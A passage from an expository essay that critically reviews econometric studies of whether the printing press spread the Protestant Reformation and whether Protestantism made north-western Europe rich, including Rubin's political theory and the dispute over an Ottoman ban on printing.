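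Rubin counts this result in favour of his instrument. Thriving towns might have welcomed both printers and new ideas, but the result suggests that towns near Mainz were not simply thriving. It is awkward for Dittmar, whose calculation starts from a link between distance and growth. If distance reduced the number of presses and presses made cities grow, distance should predict growth in Rubin's sample as well.

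The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Rubin's standard error is 0.107, about ten times Dittmar's. Suppose a press added 0.19 log points to growth, as in Dittmar's regression, and being 2.7 times as far from Mainz made a press 18 points less likely. Growth should then fall by

0.19 × 0.18 = 0.034 log points

Even Dittmar's larger estimate of 0.58 implies a fall of only about 0.10. Rubin's 95% interval, −0.15 to 0.27, includes the falls implied by both of Dittmar's estimates. Rubin's test could not have detected the effect that Dittmar reports, so it offers little assurance that the instrument is valid.

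The difference in samples probably explains some of the rest. In Dittmar's data, print cities grew much faster than other cities in Spain but almost no faster in Germany. Rubin's sample leaves out Spain and consists largely of German cities, where there was hardly any extra growth for distance to predict. The growth effect may therefore come mostly from places such as Spain, where no city became Protestant, and the conversion effect mostly from Germany. Neither study tests this directly, but it fits a check of Dittmar's that Rubin mentions, in which the growth results hold after accounting for distance from Wittenberg.

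### Adding clocks to the model

Boerner and colleagues, who had linked public clocks to early presses, also used Rubin's data to study the Reformation. In a 2019 working paper, they estimate three steps together: which towns built a clock, which acquired a press and which turned Protestant. They use past solar eclipses as the instrument for clocks, on the theory that eclipses encouraged people to build astronomical devices, and again use distance from Mainz as the instrument for presses.

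In this joint estimate, the link between clocks and presses is about 16 percentage points, weaker than Boerner and colleagues report elsewhere. They attribute the link to shared skills, since both machines required precise metalwork. About 60% of early clockmakers were smiths of some kind, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith. Towns with presses were 29 points more likely to be Lutheran by 1530 and 67 points more likely to be Calvinist by 1600. Clocks had no significant effect on religion except through the press, and Boerner and colleagues likewise describe their influence as "mostly indirect" in the published abstract.

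This answers the worry that the press is only a stand-in for the clock. But it does not independently confirm Rubin's result, because it uses his data on religion and the same instrument for presses. The size of the estimates is also a reason for caution. The effect for 1530 is little more than half of Rubin's 52 points, although his figure covers Zwingli's followers as well as Luther's. For Calvinism alone, 67 points is a very large effect, since only a third of the cities in Rubin's data were Protestant of any kind by 1600.

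### When a printer died

Dittmar and Seabold (2019) provide evidence that does not depend on geography in *New media and competition*. They examined what printers produced and how many rivals each one had, not only whether a city had a press. For a 2017 draft, *New Media and Market Structure*, they gathered records of more than 295,000 publications from over 200 cities and classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by their wording.

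Close to 40% of the cities with printing had one firm, and almost 20% had two. Firms often agreed not to compete. A working printer's death could end such an agreement, and new firms quickly moved in. These deaths were presumably unrelated to whether a city was about to change its religion, so Dittmar and Seabold used deaths shortly before 1517 as an instrument for competition.

Cities with more competition among printers before Luther's protest went on to print more religious works after it, and the effect was strongest for Protestant works. German cities with more Protestant printing were then more likely to pass laws that established the Reformation. The authors conclude that competition mattered, "rather than simply access to technology". In *Printing money*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, Dittmar says competition also mattered for changes that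 people usually credit to the technology.

A city with ten printers will lose one more often than a city with two, so the result depends on adjusting properly for the size of each city's printing trade. Still, an unusual feature of the land around Mainz cannot easily explain why cities where a printer died went on to print more Protestant books than cities where none did. The study is the best support for the claim that printing itself helped the Reformation, although it compares cities by what they printed and does not estimate the effect of having a press.

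### Luther's letters, visits and students

Überlingen and Konstanz lie eight miles apart on Lake Constance. In 1517 both were small, self-governing cities without an early press. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out its bishop, whose presence should have kept it Catholic. Überlingen burned Luther's books and stayed Catholic. One difference was that Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council.

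*Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (2020), by Becker, Hsiao and colleagues including Rubin, tested whether such contacts mattered in general. They traced Luther's letters and visits up to the end of 1522, before any city had formally adopted his reforms, and the students who enrolled at Wittenberg from 1517. Of the 300 cities they studied in the Empire, 36% of those with any contact were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6% of those without.

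Part of that gap reflects other differences between the cities. With controls, including one for having a printing press, any contact with Luther raised the chance of conversion by 12 percentage points. A visit raised it by 19 points, a letter by 14 and a student by 10. An idw press release on the findings, *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread* (2025), gives only raw shares. For example, 50% of the cities Luther visited converted, against 16% of those he did not, a gap of 34 points and nearly twice the adjusted figure.

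Even the adjusted figures may be too high, because Luther's contacts were not random. A town already drawn to his ideas was probably more likely to send him students after 1517. The authors point out that he also wrote to people in hostile cities such as Leipzig and Mainz, but they have no instrument to separate his influence from a town's existing sympathies.

They also simulated how the Reformation might have spread among 328 cities, of which 68 were actually Protestant by 1530. They started with Wittenberg and six nearby cities and let any other city convert once two of its neighbours on the trade routes had done so, but no others converted. Luther's contacts alone would have produced the true total if 56% of the cities he was in touch with had converted, but only 36% did. *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020), a summary for a general audience, concludes that his network explains much of the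 Reformation's success only in combination with trade routes. But the simulation has no starting point in Zürich, from which Zwingli's reforms spread to nearby towns, so it probably understates what trade routes could have done without Luther.

In *Competing Social Influence in Contested Diffusion*, Becker, Pfaff and colleagues compare Luther's contacts with those of the humanist Erasmus. They theorise that networks supporting the existing order can hold back a new movement. Schmidt (2026), in *Mapping Luther's Opponents*, discusses the uses and limits of network analysis for studying the Catholic side.

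In their 2020 study, Becker and colleagues write that printing cannot explain why some cities converted early and others did not. This conflicts with Rubin's earlier result, in which the estimated effect of the press, using an instrument, was largest in those same years, at 52 points. The disagreement comes largely from the method. The 2020 network study includes the press as an ordinary control. That approach had also shown no effect for 1530 in Rubin's own paper, where he rejected it as biased. Neither study estimates both effects with an instrument, so we cannot tell from them how much of the early spread was due to the press and how much to Luther's contacts.

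## Did the Reformation then make north-western Europe rich?

If printing made cities grow and made them Protestant, Protestantism may be part of the reason they grew. The German sociologist Max Weber had already argued in 1904–05 that Protestants had come to regard work and making money as a religious calling, and that this helped create modern capitalism. Rubin warns that if the press and the Reformation are linked, economists may have overstated the economic effect of one or both.

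### Richer counties, ordinary cities

Luther wanted every town to have a boys' school and a girls' school, so that all children could read the Bible. In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), Becker and Woessmann argue that reading later proved useful at work, and that this could explain why Protestants were more prosperous even if they had no special work ethic.

Becker and Woessmann studied 452 Prussian counties in the 1870s and 1880s. Mostly Protestant counties paid 9.1% more income tax per head than mostly Catholic ones. Because the Reformation in Prussia spread outwards from Wittenberg, they used distance from Wittenberg as an instrument for Protestantism, and found that Protestantism raised both literacy and prosperity. The difference in literacy was large enough to account for nearly all of the difference in prosperity. But this result depends on figures for the economic value of literacy taken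 from other research, and Conley and Kelly could not distinguish the link between Protestantism and literacy from chance.

Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, followed the populations of 272 cities in the Holy Roman Empire from 1300 to 1900 and found no such advantage. Protestant and Catholic cities grew almost identically. Protestantism made no difference even in ports, where a commercial ethic should have helped most, or in cities with many monasteries, where there was more Church property to seize. From 1555, princes could impose their religion on their subjects, so most people did not choose their faith, and ambitious people were less likely to have sorted themselves into one church. When Cantoni used distance from Wittenberg as an instrument, the estimates became positive but were statistically insignificant.

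Cantoni suggested that literacy gave Protestants an advantage only in the countryside, because by 1800 most townspeople could read whatever their religion. Edwards tested this by comparing Prussian counties within the same district. On all three measures of prosperity, the link with Protestantism was instead stronger in counties with cities, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. Cantoni's results may differ from Becker and Woessmann's partly because he used population, while they used taxes, teachers' incomes and the share of people working outside farming. By the late nineteenth century, a place could become richer without its population growing much.

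The laws that came with the Reformation may also have mattered more than the faith. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl report that German cities that adopted the Reformation's new public institutions were at least 25% larger by 1800 than similar cities that did not. After they accounted for these institutions, Protestantism itself made no difference to growth. But well-run towns may have been more likely to adopt such laws.

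### One instrument cannot separate two causes

A press could have helped a city directly, for example by teaching merchants arithmetic, or indirectly, by making the city Protestant. The total effect is the sum of the two:

total effect on growth = direct effect + (effect of a press on conversion × effect of conversion on growth)

Suppose a press added 0.58 log points to growth, as in Dittmar's larger estimate, and raised the chance of conversion to Protestantism by 50 percentage points, roughly Rubin's figure for 1530. If conversion had no effect on growth, the press's direct effect was the full 0.58. If conversion added 0.4 log points, the direct effect was 0.38, and if conversion added 1.16, the direct effect was zero. An estimate of the total effect based on distance from Mainz would be the same in all three cases, so it cannot show which is right.

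Comparing only cities of the same religion does not solve the problem. Dittmar reports that his results hold when he controls for Protestantism, but some cities may have become Protestant because they had a press. A Protestant city without a press must have converted for some other reason, such as a strong council or close ties with its neighbours, and that reason may also have affected its growth.

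When Dittmar also controlled for distance from Wittenberg, his estimates for distance from Mainz did not change, so closeness to Mainz was probably not just a stand-in for closeness to Luther. Rubin considers this result substantial support for an economic effect of printing separate from religion. But printing could still have made a town grow by helping to convert it to Protestantism. That effect would depend on the town's distance from Mainz, so controlling for distance from Wittenberg would not rule it out.

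Cantoni's result is better evidence against the religious explanation. If Protestantism did not make German cities grow, then printing added little or nothing to their growth by spreading Protestantism. However, German print cities had little extra growth to explain. Spanish print cities had much more, but Protestantism cannot explain it because none of them converted.

Rubin reports a referee's suggestion to use both distances at once, distance from Mainz for the press and distance from Wittenberg for religion. This is possible in principle because the two towns are 370 kilometres apart, so the distances differ enough. It would work only if neither distance affected growth in any other way.

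Edwards's results for Prussia make that doubtful. Income tax per head in the 1870s was about 2.5% lower in a county 10% farther from Mainz, but this may reflect the power of landlords rather than a legacy of early printing. The counties near Mainz included those of the Rhineland, where landlords were weak, and many of the distant ones were in the east, where lords kept their power over the peasants into the nineteenth century. When Edwards compared counties within districts, the estimates for distance from Mainz became too imprecise to be informative. Adding that distance to Becker and Woessmann's original calculation also shrank their estimates of the effect of Protestantism, and none remained distinguishable from zero.

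### Clergy, merchants and kings

In *Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, Rubin argues that the Reformation mattered for growth because it changed politics, and he rejects Weber's work ethic as the explanation. Comparing cities within the Empire would largely miss an effect that worked through national parliaments.

In *A (Not So) Short Summary of Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, Rubin argues that rulers stay in power through coercion or through legitimacy, the belief that they have the right to rule. Soldiers can supply coercion, and clergy, nobles or merchants can supply legitimacy. In return, these groups sometimes want money but more often want a say in the laws. The clergy, like any other interest group, ask for laws that protect their own position, and these rarely help the economy. Merchants and property owners want secure property, impartial courts and certain public works. They ask out of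 self-interest, but everyone else benefits too. Rubin does not think they should govern alone, because with too much power they demand monopolies and the economy stagnates.

Lending is an example of this bargaining. Christianity and Islam both condemned charging interest, and people in Europe and the Middle East found ways around the rule. A borrower in the Middle East could sell a rug for 100 dinars and immediately buy it back for 110, payable in a year, which amounted to a loan at 10%. Courts accepted this as two lawful sales. The method worked for small loans but was a poor basis for a bank. Middle Eastern rulers relied on the clergy for legitimacy, so they had little reason to challenge them over the rule itself. European rulers relied less on the Church and usually enforced merchants' contracts, so lending became steadily more open until the Church reinterpreted its doctrine.

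Rubin traces this difference to the origins of the two religions. Islam and the first Islamic state developed together, and Islamic doctrine required Muslims to obey rulers who followed Islamic law. Christianity began inside the Roman Empire, which already had laws and a government, and early Christians had no state to legitimise. When trade revived in Europe from the late tenth century, kings needed money from the towns and gave them representation in parliaments.

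Several centuries later, Luther had the printing press. Earlier reformers such as Jan Hus and John Wycliffe had made similar complaints without it, and the Church could silence them. Where Luther's side won, the Church could no longer legitimise the ruler. Parliaments were well placed to do so instead because they already approved taxes and laws. Taking over this role gave the propertied people who sat in them more power over policy.

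England and the Dutch Republic are Rubin's success stories. Henry VIII broke with Rome in the 1530s with Parliament's support, and in return accepted laws Parliament wanted, including one that gave landowners more freedom to decide who inherited their land. The next three monarchs were a sickly boy and the first two women to rule England. All three had weak claims to the throne and depended on Parliament, which passed hundreds of bills on industry, farming and poor relief. The Stuart kings later tried to reduce Parliament's role, but by 1689 Parliament had won.

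The Dutch revolted against Spain in 1568, and Protestant propaganda helped to mobilise them. The Catholic Church and the landed nobility sided with Spain, so the revolt's success left the urban elite in control of the Dutch parliament. The parliament drained land, improved inland transport and chartered trading companies, and wages rose sharply. Later, established businesses used their political power to protect themselves, and the Dutch lost their economic lead.

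The Spanish crown drew its legitimacy from defending Catholicism and much of its money from American silver and gold, so it had little need to bargain with its parliaments. It fought expensive wars, taxed exports and the urban middle class heavily, and persecuted Jews and Muslims. Real wages in Spain were lower in 1850 than in 1500.

The Ottoman sultans relied on their army and the clergy, especially after gaining control of Mecca and Medina in 1517. Istanbul had rich merchants, but they had no parliament. The clergy kept control of commercial law, and business partnerships under that law remained small and short-lived while Europeans developed the corporation.

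### How much of the argument rests on numbers

Rubin estimates a causal effect for only one step in this argument, from presses to conversion. Evidence for the next step comes from Germany, where Cantoni and co-authors (2018) found that the Reformation shifted power and resources from the Church to secular authorities. Rubin also cites figures showing that parliaments met much more often in Protestant countries than in Catholic ones after the sixteenth century. That is a correlation, and strong parliaments may have had other causes. The last step, from parliaments to wealth, rests on a comparison of the four countries.

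Rubin's estimates of conversion also cover neither of his success stories. England had hardly any early presses, and Henry VIII initiated the break with Rome. Printing may still have mattered, since Henry might not have had the option of joining a Reformation if there had been none in Germany. But we cannot judge how likely that is from a comparison of German towns.

The Reformation did not always strengthen parliaments either. As Cantoni recounts in his earlier paper, the theologian Ernst Troeltsch thought that Lutheranism handed economic affairs to territorial princes and so encouraged absolute rule. In the eastern province of Prussia, at least half the counties were more than 90% Protestant in 1871, yet Edwards describes its feudal institutions as among the worst for growth in the kingdom. The largely Catholic Rhineland was far more advanced. When the Church lost power, a parliament could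 take it, but so could a prince or a landlord. Rubin's account therefore needs another reason why property owners gained so much power in England and the Dutch Republic, such as the strength of their parliaments before the Reformation.

### Did the sultans ban printing?

The Ottoman case should be a good test of Rubin's theory, because he offers a specific reason why a government would reject the press. In his summary, he states as fact that the Ottomans banned printing in Arabic script in 1485, on pain of death, and kept the ban until 1727. He points out that they allowed printing in other scripts. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenians had one in the 1560s. Arabic was the script of the Koran, and Rubin argues that the sultans were protecting the clergy's monopoly on interpreting it.

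Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, turned this into a model in which a ruler wants as much tax revenue as possible:

ruler's revenue = ruler's share of the surplus × total surplus

Suppose that printing would raise the country's surplus from 100 to 120. If it also weakened the clergy, people might pay their taxes less willingly, and the ruler's share might fall from 20% to 15%. His revenue would then fall from 20 to 18, so he would be better off without printing even though the country would be poorer. If the share fell less, he might allow all printing or only some uses. The model also explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly, since guns helped them conquer territory and made taxes easier to collect. But the model is not based on measurements of how much printing would have changed the surplus or the ruler's share, so it shows only that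 a ban could have served the sultan's interests.

The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined the evidence in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, recounts that historians had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. The first, from 1588, ordered officials to let European merchants sell Arabic books. The second, from 1727, allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

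Schwartz traced the story to André Thevet, a French travel writer who knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote in 1584, without giving evidence, that two sultans had forbidden their people to use printed books. A century later, Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, denied there was such a ban.

Coşgel and his co-authors conceded in their 2012 revision that nobody had shown the 1485 edict to be genuine. A critic had pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Coşgel and his co-authors still argued that some severe restriction must have existed, because Müteferrika asked for permission to print and the decree granting it promised that printing would "not again be hidden".

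This is weak evidence, because printers elsewhere sought official privileges without needing to overturn a ban, and Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika printed the decree in his first book to promote his press. Coşgel and colleagues mention in a footnote that Christians in Aleppo were printing the New Testament in Arabic script from 1706, two decades before the supposed ban ended. Either there was no general ban on the script by then, or the authorities did not enforce it.

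Printing in Arabic script came late to the Ottoman Empire even without a ban, and clerical influence may be part of the reason. Müteferrika was not allowed to print religious books, probably the most profitable kind, and that restriction lasted until 1802. Demand may also have been low. Only about 2–3% of Ottoman subjects could read around 1800, compared with 10–30% of western Europeans in the sixteenth century, though late printing may have kept literacy down. Müteferrika had published only 17 books by 1743, and others added 16 by the end of the century.

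The Ottoman Empire also had a thriving trade in handwritten books. Kathryn Schwartz found that printing in nineteenth-century Cairo grew out of this trade, and that people took it up because it was practical and profitable (Blair and Zeghal 2025, *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*). In her abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, she objects even to asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because doing so makes Europe's experience the standard.

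If there was no Ottoman ban on printing, Rubin loses his clearest example of a ruler blocking a useful technology to please the clergy. He can still argue that Ottoman merchants lacked political power, and his account of why England and the Dutch Republic overtook Spain is unaffected.

### Doctrine, accident and rival states

Rubin insists that he does not blame Islam for the Middle East's economic decline, except in that it was better than Christianity at legitimising rulers. Chaney (2017), in a review of *Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, replies that the argument therefore still depends partly on Islamic doctrine. Some early Muslim thinkers rejected any union of religious and political leadership, and others put reason above religious authority. Chaney suggests that the clergy gained their power largely by accident. In the ninth century, the caliphs tried to force religious scholars to submit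 and failed. They also began to rely on slave soldiers, and over time they lost power to the army while the scholars came to dominate civil society.

If Chaney is right, Rubin's theory may explain how powerful clergy held back the economy but not how they became powerful. Rubin leaves some room for this, saying that each step made the next more likely but not inevitable, and that the Middle East was not destined to fall behind. He also stresses that his theory fits the Middle East's early lead, because in the first Islamic centuries a shared religion brought law and order to a divided region and helped trade.

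Koyama (2017), in a review of *Rulers, Religion, and Riches*, admires the book but thinks it pays too little attention to Europe's division into many competing states. Rubin notes that a printer in trouble could cross a border and work for a rival prince. Political division could therefore be another omitted variable, because it may have helped the press, the Reformation and economic growth. Koyama wonders whether the Islamic world would have developed differently if it had been divided into a dozen competing states, and whether repeated invasions from the Eurasian steppe helped keep its clergy powerful.

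Koyama also asks whether the theory works elsewhere. India, China and Japan were richer than western Europe around the year 1000 and had fallen behind by 1800. To explain this in the same way, Rubin would have to identify who legitimised their rulers and show that merchants had little say in their laws.
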